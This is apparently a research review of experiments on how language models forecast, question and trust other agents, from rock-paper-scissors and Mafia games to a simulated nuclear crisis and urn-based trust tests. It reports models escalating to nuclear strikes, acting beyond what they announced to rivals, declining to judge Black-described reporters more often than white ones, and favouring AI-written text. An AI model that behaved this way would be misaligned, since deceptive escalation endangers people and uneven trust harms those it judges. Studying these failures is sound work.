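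The results fit this explanation. GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini systems won more often than people did and found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates against the fixed-pattern bots. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. None of the players could exploit the most complex fixed pattern. Wang and colleagues contrast these results with a 2024 study of shorter games, in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people.

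A program can predict a player's moves without working the way the player does, and Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses. The programs also describe the average person, so they may miss skilled players who track longer patterns. They don't show whether a player is overconfident either. Testing that would require asking the player for a forecast and comparing it with the bot's known 90%.

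### Confidence about a hidden chess piece

In Joshi's chess variant, each player's king starts as the royal piece. From its fourth turn, a player can secretly transfer royal status to another piece, and can do so again after 15 more moves. The software logs every transfer. On each turn, the language model chooses a move and gives probabilities for the enemy pieces it rates most likely to be royal. Its opponent is a fixed program that doesn't adapt to the language model's estimates.

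In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. Only one of them was royal, although about 31 or more should have been if those forecasts had been calibrated.

Joshi compared the forecasts with a matched baseline that gives every remaining enemy piece an equal probability, which is 1/16 at the start and 1/8 once half the pieces are gone. A fixed percentage would be a poor comparison because the number of possible answers keeps changing. When Flash-Lite captured a piece, its Brier score for that piece averaged 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for the baseline. Flash-Lite's score was about seven times the baseline's in each of two separate batches of games.

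However, captures aren't a representative sample of Flash-Lite's beliefs. A player can capture only the pieces it can reach, and those are less likely to include the royal piece. The matched baseline adjusts for the number of pieces but not for which are exposed.

This selection effect can explain only a small part of the result. With 12 enemy pieces on the board, for example, random capturing would find the royal one in about five of 62 captures. Exposure might plausibly reduce that number from five to one, but it can't explain forecasts that implied at least 31. Flash-Lite could also see which pieces were exposed, and it chose the captures itself. A calibrated forecaster would have given exposed pieces a lower probability, so its forecasts would match the frequencies among the pieces it took.

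The selection effect limits how far the figure of 1 in 62 applies, because Flash-Lite's confident beliefs about pieces it didn't capture may have been right more often. Joshi therefore also scored every piece that Flash-Lite named, captured or not. Flash-Lite's Brier score was still worse than the baseline's, by 0.059 in one batch and 0.070 in the other. These gaps are smaller than at captures, but selection by capture can't have caused them.

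That check leaves out the opening turns, when the rules guarantee that the king is still royal. An earlier analysis included them and found no difference between Flash-Lite and the baseline. A fair baseline needs to use any information the rules give, but this one ignored them and spread its probability over all 16 pieces. Flash-Lite had read the rules, so its advantage on the easy early turns hid its later errors.

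Joshi also counted confident captures by other systems:

| System | Confident captures | Royal piece captured | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 | 2 | 4–40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 | 15–49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, longer answers allowed | 10 | 4 | 17–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 | 22–79% |

These systems also chose among exposed pieces, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro found the royal piece half the time, which is further evidence that the selection effect doesn't force the success rate close to zero. Eight captures are too few to show whether the model was calibrated.

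A more serious doubt is whether the result has much to do with other agents. Flash-Lite was also the worst calibrated of 15 language models on ConfidenceBench, which asks ordinary questions. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident system would look bad everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error at captures came from its high-confidence forecasts. But the Brier score makes this likely for any overconfident system, because a 90% forecast of something that doesn't happen adds 0.81, while a 10% forecast adds only 0.01. A more informative test would be to ask the same questions when the software moves the royal status at random instead of letting an opponent choose. If Flash-Lite were just as overconfident, the problem would not be specific to predicting another player.

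The game also can't show that Flash-Lite missed clues. After the opening, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker, did reliably better than assigning equal probabilities, largely because the opponent times its transfers almost at random. The right response was to spread probability widely, which Flash-Lite often failed to do.

The system's beliefs also didn't seem to guide its captures. In one analysis, about 74% of its captures were of pieces it hadn't named, roughly the rate expected by chance. Many of its confident captures may therefore have been ordinary chess moves rather than attempts to win by taking the royal piece. A safeguard that let the system act alone whenever it reported high confidence would still have allowed them.

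Usable answers also became rarer as games went on. Flash-Lite gave a valid move and valid probabilities on 86% of its first 25 turns but only 48% of the next 25, so its mid-game scores cover only about half of those turns. On isolated positions, 89% of its answers were valid, so a quick test outside the game would have missed most of the problem.

### What programs leave out about people

A researcher can look up the probability of a program's next move, but not of a person's. Xie and colleagues note that their opponents' recorded beliefs are exact for those algorithms but haven't been tested as an account of what goes on in people's minds. A system that predicts a depth-2 opponent well may still fail to predict someone who gets bored or chooses a favourite place for luck.

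People also adapt to the system. In one of the kitchens, people learned which route the self-play agent kept taking and stayed out of its way, which the stand-in couldn't do. Carroll and colleagues think this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the stand-in. When the human partner adjusts like this, a team score can hide errors in the system's model of that partner.

Yu and colleagues found that programs that imitate people covered only a narrow part of the ways in which people really played. In the most complex onion-only kitchen, the agent trained with varied preferences scored about the same as its best rival when both played with imitators. It scored significantly higher than that rival with real people, an advantage that a test using only imitators would have missed. Where tomatoes were available, it was also the only agent that ever correctly added them to a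 pot that already held some.

When the other players are human, researchers can still know part of the answer by assigning the players' secrets, as in social deduction games such as Werewolf, where each player has a hidden role. Researchers then know who the werewolf is and can check every belief about who it is. They still don't know how likely a particular person was to bluff, so they have to score forecasts of bluffing against what the person did over many games.

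## Language models predicting each other in long games

When the players in a hidden-role game are language models, researchers can also ask each one at every step what it believes. But asking can change how a system plays, as Xie and colleagues found in hide-and-seek. *MafiaScope* (Karpov, 2026) avoids this by keeping the questions out of the game. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) introduces a nuclear crisis simulation in which players must forecast their rival's move every turn and can use the forecast when choosing their own.

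### Private questions on copied conversations

Karpov has language models play Mafia, a party game much like Werewolf. Two of the seven players are secretly the Mafia, who kill someone each night. The others include a doctor, who can save a victim. Each day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate someone.

A language model reached over the internet usually keeps no memory between requests, so the game software sends it the whole conversation whenever it needs a move. Karpov uses this to question players without their knowledge:

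1. After each public statement, the software pauses the game and copies each living player's conversation.
2. It adds questions to the copy, such as what role each other player has, how confident the player is, and how the others feel about it.
3. It compares the answers about roles with the true roles, and the answers about feelings with what the other players privately reported at the same point.
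4. It discards the copy and continues the game from the original.

To check that questioning players doesn't change how they play, Karpov ran 120 games with questioning and 120 without. The Mafia won 84 games (70.0%) with it and 89 (74.2%) without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the results are also compatible with a drop of as much as 15 percentage points in the Mafia's win rate. The better reason to trust the method is that the questions never enter the conversation a player uses to choose its moves. However, the questions took 631 requests in an average game, on top of the 27 for moves.

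A language model may answer the same question differently in identical copies of a conversation, so a single answer may not be reliable. Karpov hasn't measured how often the answers differed. An auditor can ask the question in several copies and average the answers, which isn't possible with a person, who would remember the first question.

### Overconfidence about roles and suspicion

In Karpov's main batch, DeepSeek's language model deepseek-chat played 32 games in July 2026, 21 in English and 11 in Russian. Players guessed each other's roles and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each guess.

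The table shows how often the guesses at each level of confidence were correct:

| Stated confidence | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 360 | 46.4% |
| 40–59 | 2,320 | 43.0% |
| 60–79 | 3,338 | 46.0% |
| 80–99 | 994 | 54.6% |

For judgements with a stated confidence below 80, accuracy didn't rise with confidence. Judgements made at 80 to 99 were right more often, but their accuracy was still about 30 percentage points below the stated confidence. The four confidence groups had a resolution of about 0.001, compared with a base uncertainty of 0.249, so the confidence values were almost no help in deciding which judgements to trust. In a second batch of 30 DeepSeek games, with differently worded questions, accuracy in the highest confidence group was 25 points below the stated confidence. In 100 games played by the older GPT-4o-mini, the gap was 36 points.

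Players also committed to guesses before they had useful evidence. At the start of the game, players on the villagers' side answered "unknown" about 75% of the time. One round later they did so only 23% of the time, but their guesses were no more accurate than assigning the remaining roles at random (42.4% against 43.0%). In the following round, accuracy rose to 58.4%, against 45.1% for random assignment. Part of this improvement came from eliminations, which reveal roles and leave fewer possibilities. Each question also repeated the player's previous assessment, which may have made players more committed to it without new evidence.

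The players also overestimated how much others suspected them. They predicted suspicion 1.53 times as often as the other players' answers indicated it. Karpov compares this with the spotlight effect, people's tendency to overestimate how much others notice them.

The direction of this error is better established than its size. To decide whether one player suspects another, Karpov uses the first player's guess about the second player's role and requires a minimum confidence in that guess. The ratio is 1.32 with a minimum of 30, 1.53 with 50, and 3.05 with 70. The minimum also affects whether the predictions are more accurate than always giving the most common attitude. At 50, players correctly predicted another player's attitude 54.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the constant answer. At 70, they were right 70.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the constant answer.

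### Do the private answers affect the votes?

Innocent players voted for the top suspect in their private answers 64.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% by chance, so the answers were clearly related to behaviour. But a rule that ignores the private answers and predicts a vote for whoever the other players have accused most was right 58.8% of the time. Much of the match between answers and votes may therefore be due to both following the public discussion.

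The timing of the question matters too. Answers collected just after a vote matched that vote 95.1% of the time, because players tended to repeat what they had just done. An auditor who included these answers would overestimate how well beliefs predict actions.

Karpov also tested whether a different vote would have changed the result, using 16 votes by innocent players in games that the Mafia won. In eight cases the player had assessed the others correctly but voted badly, and in the other eight its assessment was wrong. For each vote, the software generated 500 alternative statements from the same frozen conversation. It then played the game to the end from the original statement and from the 19 alternatives that differed most from the other statements.

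When the player's assessment was correct, the villagers won 7 of 46 replays in which the player voted for a real Mafia member, compared with 2 of 114 with other votes. When the assessment was wrong, voting for a Mafia member made no clear difference. Players with a wrong assessment also rarely changed their minds. On average, 87% of the 500 alternatives contained the same vote, compared with 68% for players with a correct assessment.

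This design can distinguish a belief-action gap from a wrong agent model, but the estimates are rough because each set of 160 replays comes from only eight votes.

### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

In February 2026, Payne published a simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The systems played 21 games totaling 329 turns, including a few games against copies of themselves. A player could win outright by gaining a large enough lead in territory. Twelve of the games also had a deadline, at which the player with more territory won.

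Both players move at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before moving, each player assesses the situation and its rival, then forecasts the rival's next action with low, medium or high confidence. The player then announces an intended action and chooses its actual action, which may differ.

Payne gives every action a value on an escalation scale that the players can't see. Complete surrender is −95, all-out conventional war is 100, a limited nuclear strike is 450 and full nuclear war is 1,000. The table compares the forecasts with what rivals did. A negative signed error means the system underestimated the rival's aggression.

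| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (approximate) | 280 | 190 | 180 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 97 | 85 | 149 |
| Signed error, in points | −43 | +6 | +55 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 59% | 66% | 51% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 11% | 6% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression. On the second turn of one game, for example, it expected Claude to probe the border (50 points), but Claude moved tactical nuclear weapons forward (175 points). Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression on average, and Claude had almost no overall bias.

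The scale makes these errors hard to interpret. A forecast of 50 is within 50 points of every action from a return to pre-crisis positions to all-out conventional war, so a forecast can count as accurate without distinguishing a skirmish from an invasion. Adjacent nuclear options can be 150 points apart. The published results also don't compare the forecasts with a baseline, such as assuming that the rival will repeat its last action.

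Differences in the games also affect the comparison between systems. GPT-5.2 played one 40-turn game against a copy of itself, in which neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. That game must account for about 80 of its 280 forecasts. If its average error in that game were 30 points, its average error against the other systems would be about 124, compared with the published average of 97 across all 280 forecasts.

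The players gave a confidence level with every forecast, but the published appendix breaks down accuracy only by system. The results therefore show errors and bias, but not whether the systems were overconfident. Anyone with the full records could check whether high-confidence forecasts were right more often than low-confidence ones. Testing calibration would also require defining "high" numerically, such as at least 80%.

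Another problem is the simulation's accident rule, which *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises. When a player chose an action at the nuclear level, the software sometimes replaced it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive, but never with a milder one. The rival saw only the final action. The software made 46 such replacements, two of which turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war.

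Payne's examples compare forecasts with the final action, so accidents make players seem to underestimate their rivals' intended aggression more than they did. If an accident added 200 points on average, accidents would have raised the average across all actions by about 14 points. That could explain part of GPT-5.2's bias but probably not most of it. It would also mean Gemini overestimated its rivals' intended aggression by more than the table shows.

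### Projecting one's own reasoning onto a rival

A player projects when it assumes that its rival thinks as it does. The self-play cooks in *Overcooked* did this because they had trained with no other kind of partner. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 sometimes projected too. It noticed that Claude's actions often went further than its announcements and attributed this to "poor self-calibration". On Payne's reading, GPT-5.2 failed to consider that the mismatch might be deliberate because it valued consistency and restraint itself.

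Claude's behaviour followed a pattern. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, they went further than announced 70% of the time and fell short only 3% of the time. So GPT-5.2 probably misread Claude, but that doesn't show that it was projecting. The prompt had asked it how well Claude understood its own abilities, and "poor self-calibration" is a natural answer. Some of Claude's escalations may also have been accidents outside its control. Payne describes projection as occasional but doesn't report how often it happened.

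Another quotation is even weaker evidence of insight into a rival, because GPT-5.2 may have been repeating its prompt. On the third turn of a game against Gemini, it wrote that the rival leader's profile suggested dramatic gestures and a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. Payne includes this among the assessments that emerged during play, but one side's briefing had already described the opposing leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance.

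The average errors are better evidence of projection because nobody chose them to fit a story. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's own actions averaged 78 points, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. Over all the games, GPT-5.2 predicted too little aggression and Gemini predicted too much, so each erred towards its own behaviour. But Claude was about as aggressive as Gemini and had almost no bias.

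Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve projection, is that GPT-5.2 made the same moderate forecast for everyone. A player that did this would underestimate aggressive rivals and overestimate restrained ones. Without a deadline, the other systems were much more aggressive than GPT-5.2, so such a forecast would give it a negative signed error.

Karpov's method of copying conversations could help decide between these explanations. An auditor could give GPT-5.2 and Gemini the same record of Claude's play, then ask each system, in separate copies of the conversation, what it would do in Claude's position and what Claude will do next. If GPT-5.2 would choose a mild action and forecasts a mild one, while Gemini would choose an aggressive action and forecasts an aggressive one, projection becomes much more likely, because both systems had the same evidence.

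Projection might also explain why players in the Mafia games expected so much suspicion. Innocent players predicted suspicion 1.84 times as often as it occurred, compared with 1.08 times for Mafia members. Innocent players don't know who the Mafia are, so they may suspect others and assume those players suspect them in return.

An earlier version of the question encouraged this assumption with a sentence suggesting that people may sense when someone suspects them. Karpov ran five games with that sentence and five without it. The ratio was 1.58 with it and 1.48 without it, so the sentence wasn't the main cause. But both versions showed players their own assessments of the others' roles just before asking how the others felt about them. A further test could leave those assessments out.

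### Trusting a pattern after the incentives change

Suppose a supplier accepts 50 low offers in a row because it wants to keep the buyer's business. A buying agent that starts by treating every walk-out rate as equally likely will forecast about a 2% chance that the supplier walks out on the next offer. Then the supplier learns that the next order will be the last. The record hasn't changed, but the supplier has lost its main reason for accepting low offers, so the forecast may be much too low.

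A deadline had a similar effect in the nuclear simulation. A losing player can wait while many turns remain, but waiting on the last turn means certain defeat. GPT-5.2's actions averaged 78 points without a deadline and 200 with one. Against the other two systems, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

Its rivals sometimes failed to expect the change. In one game, Claude was close to winning with two turns left. It wrote that GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out a nuclear threat and that its resolve might therefore "be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. Payne describes four such surprises:

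| Scenario and turn | Forecast | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for minerals, turn 15 of 15 | Claude: major conventional attack (80) | Limited nuclear strike (450) |
| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude: nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat against cities (850) |
| Threat to the regime, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini: all-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) |
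| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini: nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) |

Accidents raised GPT-5.2's last two choices to full nuclear war, but they don't explain the surprises, because even the actions GPT-5.2 itself chose were 370 to 625 points above the forecasts.

It is less clear that the rivals went wrong by trusting an old pattern. The surprise on turn 5 came long before the deadline, in a scenario where both players read in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive. As Payne acknowledges, the deadline games also had different stories from the others, so the deadline may not have caused all of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour.

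The forecasts are ambiguous because each player could name only one action. If Gemini had assigned a 70% probability to restraint and 30% to a nuclear attack, it would still have forecast restraint. Just before one of the surprises, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but couldn't include it in its forecast. Gemini may instead have assigned the danger a reasonable probability that the answer format couldn't record.

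These four cases are also a selection of memorable failures. The published results don't show how forecast errors changed as a deadline approached, or how often a rival correctly expected GPT-5.2 to escalate. One set of ratings suggests that rivals detected a change. Rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 67% of the time in games with a deadline and 43% of the time in games without one.

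A better test would start from one recorded game, stopped at a point where GPT-5.2 is losing. An auditor could make two copies that differ only in whether the game ends this turn or has 20 more turns left, then run GPT-5.2 a hundred times from each copy to measure how often it escalates. Its rival would be given the same two copies and state a probability for each action GPT-5.2 might take.

If GPT-5.2 escalated in 10% of runs when turns remained and in 60% on the last turn, a rival that forecast 10% in both cases would be relying on GPT-5.2's earlier behavior.

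### Small samples and leading prompts

*Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?* objects that Payne's study has no confidence intervals, no human players for comparison and no test of differently worded prompts. The lack of human players matters less than the other two omissions for measuring forecasts, since forecasts can be checked against what the rival did.

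The simulation produced about 650 forecasts, but forecasts from the same game aren't independent. If GPT-5.2 misjudges Claude on turn 5, it will probably misjudge it on turn 6 too. A standard formula estimates how many independent forecasts would carry the same information:

**effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

Here n is the number of forecasts, m is the number per game and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same game. GPT-5.2 made about 280 forecasts, or about 20 for each of the 14 times it played a side. If ρ were 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 42 independent forecasts.

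Karpov deals with this by resampling whole games. It draws 32 games at random from the 32 in the main batch, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. Doing this many times shows how much the result depends on which games happened to be played. The estimate for the overestimate of suspicion is 1.53, with a 95% interval of 1.44 to 1.64.

GPT-5.2's reversal at deadlines is based on even less data, because each game has only one winner. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least as uneven as winning none of four games and six of eight would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its average action level is further evidence that its behaviour changed, although it also comes from only a few games.

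Differently worded prompts might give different results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English. Karpov found overconfidence in both English and Russian, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would underestimate its rivals in another language.

Payne's prompts asked players to assess their rival's credibility, their rival's self-knowledge and their own forecasting skill. A language model will usually write such an assessment when asked, even if it would not otherwise have considered the matter. The players then saw these assessments when they made their forecasts, so the questions may have affected the forecasts as well as the explanations. Running some games without the assessment step would show how much difference it makes.

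The briefings also gave each leader a personality. Payne had every system play both sides and found that each kept its own style, so the assigned personalities didn't determine how the systems behaved. The personalities could still have influenced what rivals expected. An auditor could test this by swapping the two leaders' descriptions while keeping the record of moves the same. If the forecasts changed, the forecaster would be relying partly on the description of its rival.

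## Experiments that change only the description of the other agent

Swapping two leaders' descriptions in a crisis game is one example of a more general design. A researcher writes one message and randomly chooses which description of the sender to attach each time. If a language model gives the message more weight when the sender is described as a professor than as a pupil, the description must be the cause, because everything else is the same.

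A system can be right to give two sources different weights. For example, a buying agent should take a claim about a supplier's debts more seriously from the supplier's accountant than from a rival firm. To show that a system gives a source too little weight, the researcher also has to know how much weight the source deserves. In October 2026, Arnold and colleagues published an experiment in which every source deserves the same weight, which the researcher can calculate with simple arithmetic.

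### What a report is worth

The experiment uses two urns. The red urn contains mostly red chips, and the blue urn contains the same share of blue ones. The software picks an urn, and a language model has to estimate the probability that it picked the red one. The model sees one chip from that urn. A simulated participant then draws another and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the researchers don't tell the model this, so it has to estimate the participant's reliability, q, from only a short description such as "a French participant".

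Suppose that 75% of the chips in the red urn are red, and the participant reports a red chip.

1. If the urn is red, the participant can report red by drawing a red chip and telling the truth, or by drawing a blue chip and misreporting it. With q at 0.8, the probability is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.
2. If the urn is blue, the same calculation gives 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.
3. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds that the urn is red by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

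For any reliability q and any share p of red chips in the red urn, the multiplier is

**[(1 − p) + q(2p − 1)] / [p − q(2p − 1)]**

Arnold and colleagues define the worth of a report as the logarithm of this number, because the logarithms of successive multipliers add up.

If the language model's own chip was red, the odds before the report are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The report should raise this to about 85%. A perfectly reliable report would raise it to 90%, as much as a second red chip would. At a reliability of one half, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 75%.

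The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, most of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for ten configurations. They ran each configuration for 30 sessions with each of 22 descriptions, a total of 6,600 sessions. In every configuration except Haiku's, the arithmetic was almost perfect, so errors in the final probability came from the model's estimate of the reporter.

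### Refusing to judge and trusting less

Many estimates of reliability were exactly 0.5, but in every configuration at most 1.4% of sessions produced an estimate between 0.5 and 0.6. This gap suggests that the systems first determine whether to judge the reporter at all, and estimate a reliability only if they do. If 0.5 were simply the lowest level of trust, we would expect some estimates of 0.55. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged that answer, but it remained common in a rerun without the definition.

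A reporter's overall reliability therefore depends on two quantities:

**overall reliability = (1 − decline rate) × mean trust + decline rate × 0.5**

Mean trust is the average estimate in the sessions where the system judged the reporter. Suppose it is 0.8 for two groups, but the system declines to judge one group 46% of the time and the other 9%. If each declined judgment counts as 0.5, the first group's overall reliability is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.662, and the second group's is 0.91 × 0.8 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.773. The first group's reports therefore count for much less, even though the system trusts both groups equally on average when it judges them.

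Those decline rates are from Luna at high effort, for reporters described as Black and as white. The table shows this configuration and five others, with the figure for reporters described as Black first in each pair.

| Configuration | Decline rate | Mean trust when judged | Difference in overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
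| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

Only Luna showed the large racial gap in decline rates. Terra declined white-described reporters more often, the differences for Haiku and Sonnet could be chance, and Opus never declined anyone. Fable is a separate case because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions before the model could answer. The filter blocked 66% of sessions with Black-described reporters and 41% of those with white-described reporters.

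An audit that drops refusals would get Luna's bias backwards, because Luna rated Black-described reporters as slightly more reliable when it judged them. An audit that counts refusals as 0.5 and compares averages can also miss the bias. Luna at high effort declined to judge a Black male professor 27% of the time and a white one 10% of the time, but the average for both was 0.77. Luna must therefore have given the Black professor about 0.87 when it judged him, which was too high, compared with 0.80 for the white professor. The mean squared distance from the true reliability was at least 0.028 for the Black professor and could have been as low as 0.009 for the white one.

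An estimate of 0.5 can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger might consider every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the average of those is 0.5. The error is to give this answer more often for some descriptions than for others when the descriptions carry no information about honesty. Race had this effect, but systems also declined reporters more often when the prompt described them as tall, left-handed or late.

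Luna's written explanations suggest that it reacts to particular words. At high effort, it declined "an Indigenous participant" 67% of the time, but only 3% of its explanations mentioned identity, compared with 65% when it declined a "Black" participant. In Spanish, the OpenAI models often cited identity when they declined an *afrodescendiente* participant but never when they declined a *negro* one. These explanations are weak evidence about causes, because Luna and Opus both wrote that they had no information about a participant's honesty, yet Luna gave 0.5 and Opus gave 0.9.

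### Why warnings made it worse

Arnold and colleagues tested a warning that an engineer might add to the prompt to address this problem. They told Luna, at low effort, that the reporter's statements "are not always accurate", which should lower trust a little for everyone. Mean trust fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77, but Luna refused to judge far more reporters. It now declined 72% of those described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% of those described as white, up from 13%. If mean trust was the same for both groups, the implied overall reliabilities were about 0.58 and 0.67, well below the true 0.8.

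Telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant also backfired. Luna then declined 63% to 93% of reporters in every group, including those with no description. Treatment became more equal mainly because Luna discarded most reporters' information.

The researchers then scored the estimates over twelve rounds with the same reporter. Each round's score was 1 minus the Brier score of the stated reliability, so higher was better.

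Scoring alone mostly made the results worse. When Luna knew that it would be scored but didn't learn whether any report was true, it declined at least 97% of reporters in the first round and kept its estimate at 0.5. Terra and Sonnet also declined most reporters. Haiku declined fewer than before, and Opus didn't change. The models that declined more reporters may have done so because 0.5 is the safest answer, scoring exactly 0.75 whatever happens. An estimate of 0.8 averages 0.84 for these reporters, but it scores 0.96 after a true report and only 0.36 after a false one.

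Scoring helped when the software also revealed after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 in the first round to 0.76 in the last, close to the value given by Laplace's rule of succession, (true reports + 1) / (total reports + 2). In four of the five configurations tested this way, the gap between Black- and white-described reporters with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds.

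The systems reached this result in different ways. Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined nearly everyone at first and then learned to trust them. Opus trusted everyone at first, especially the reporter described as Black, and then lowered its estimates. The method requires several reports from the same source and a way to check them, so it can't help with a supplier who makes a single claim that nobody verifies.

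### Do AI systems favour text written by AI systems?

Several experiments test whether language models give different weight to people and to other AI systems. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model, and asked the models to choose which item to recommend.

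The language models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while human raters chose it 36% of the time. The difference was smaller for paper abstracts (78% for the models against 61% for humans) and film summaries (70% against 58%). When GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries, the models and humans chose the films it described about equally often. The five models making the choices were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Their developers have since replaced all of them.

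The experiment by Laurito and colleagues changes the text and never labels the author, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a description. The language models may just be responding to better writing. The study included human raters to test this, and for products the gap between the models' and the raters' preferences is too large for better writing to explain easily. But there were only 13 raters, with six for each type of item, so the human percentages are rough.

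The language models seem to share a preference for model-written text rather than each favouring its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data by comparing each model's choices about its own writing with its choices about the other four models' writing. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. Every model, whoever its developer, chose products with GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time.

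*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, reached a different conclusion after having language models screen résumés. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports that the models preferred résumés they had written to those written by humans or by other language models, and puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 88%. The two results may be compatible, because Laurito and colleagues never showed a language model its own text next to another model's. A small preference for familiar phrasing would be easier to see in that comparison.

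### Labels on a wrong majority

To test whether the label "AI" matters by itself, researchers have to keep the other agent's words the same. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight language models questions with one right answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The researchers changed only the participants' labels and measured how often the models abandoned their own answer for the group's.

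| Description of the seven participants | Language model adopted their wrong answer | Clearly different from no description? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | – |
| AI assistants, like the language model | 17.4% | Yes |
| People | 11.8% | No |
| The language model's own family | 16.4% | No |
| GPT models, a different family | 6.9% | Yes |
| The same arbitrary colour group | 16.4% | Yes |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | Yes |

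The language models followed fellow AI systems more than unlabelled participants, but they didn't clearly discount people. The result for their own family is uncertain, though 10 of the 12 models conformed more to it. The other family was always GPT, so the low figure for that family may partly reflect something specific to the name. But an arbitrary colour had an even larger effect, which suggests that being told of a different group is enough to produce the effect.

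Since the majority was always wrong, ignoring it always looked like good judgement, so most of the experiment couldn't detect whether a system dismisses GPT models even when they are right. One variation hints at such dismissiveness. When the wrong majority belonged to the language model's own group, a correct answer from a single outsider raised the model's conformity with the majority to 21.4%, higher than when nobody dissented.

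Asking the language models to reason before they answered halved conformity to unlabelled participants, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group labels. But in the urn experiment, higher reasoning effort increased Luna's racial gap in decline rates from 21 to 39 points. One explanation is that reasoning helps when a system can work out the answer for itself, and Luna couldn't work out a reporter's honesty from the description.

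### Human experts, algorithms and other language models

An AI system that delegates may have to choose between a person and an algorithm. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, measured trust in two ways. They asked eight language models from 2024 to rate from 1 to 100 how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. In a separate experiment, they showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right about 90% of the time and the other about 50%.

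All eight models gave the human experts higher ratings on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B). But when they had to bet, they favoured the algorithm. In predictions of student performance, they bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time, although it was the better predictor in only half of the trials. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the two predictors as algorithms A and B, so the words "human" and "algorithm" had caused it.

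The published regression shows how strongly the label could outweigh the record. It implies that, on a typical task, a smaller language model picked the better predictor about 78% of the time when that was the algorithm and 31% of the time when it was the expert, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

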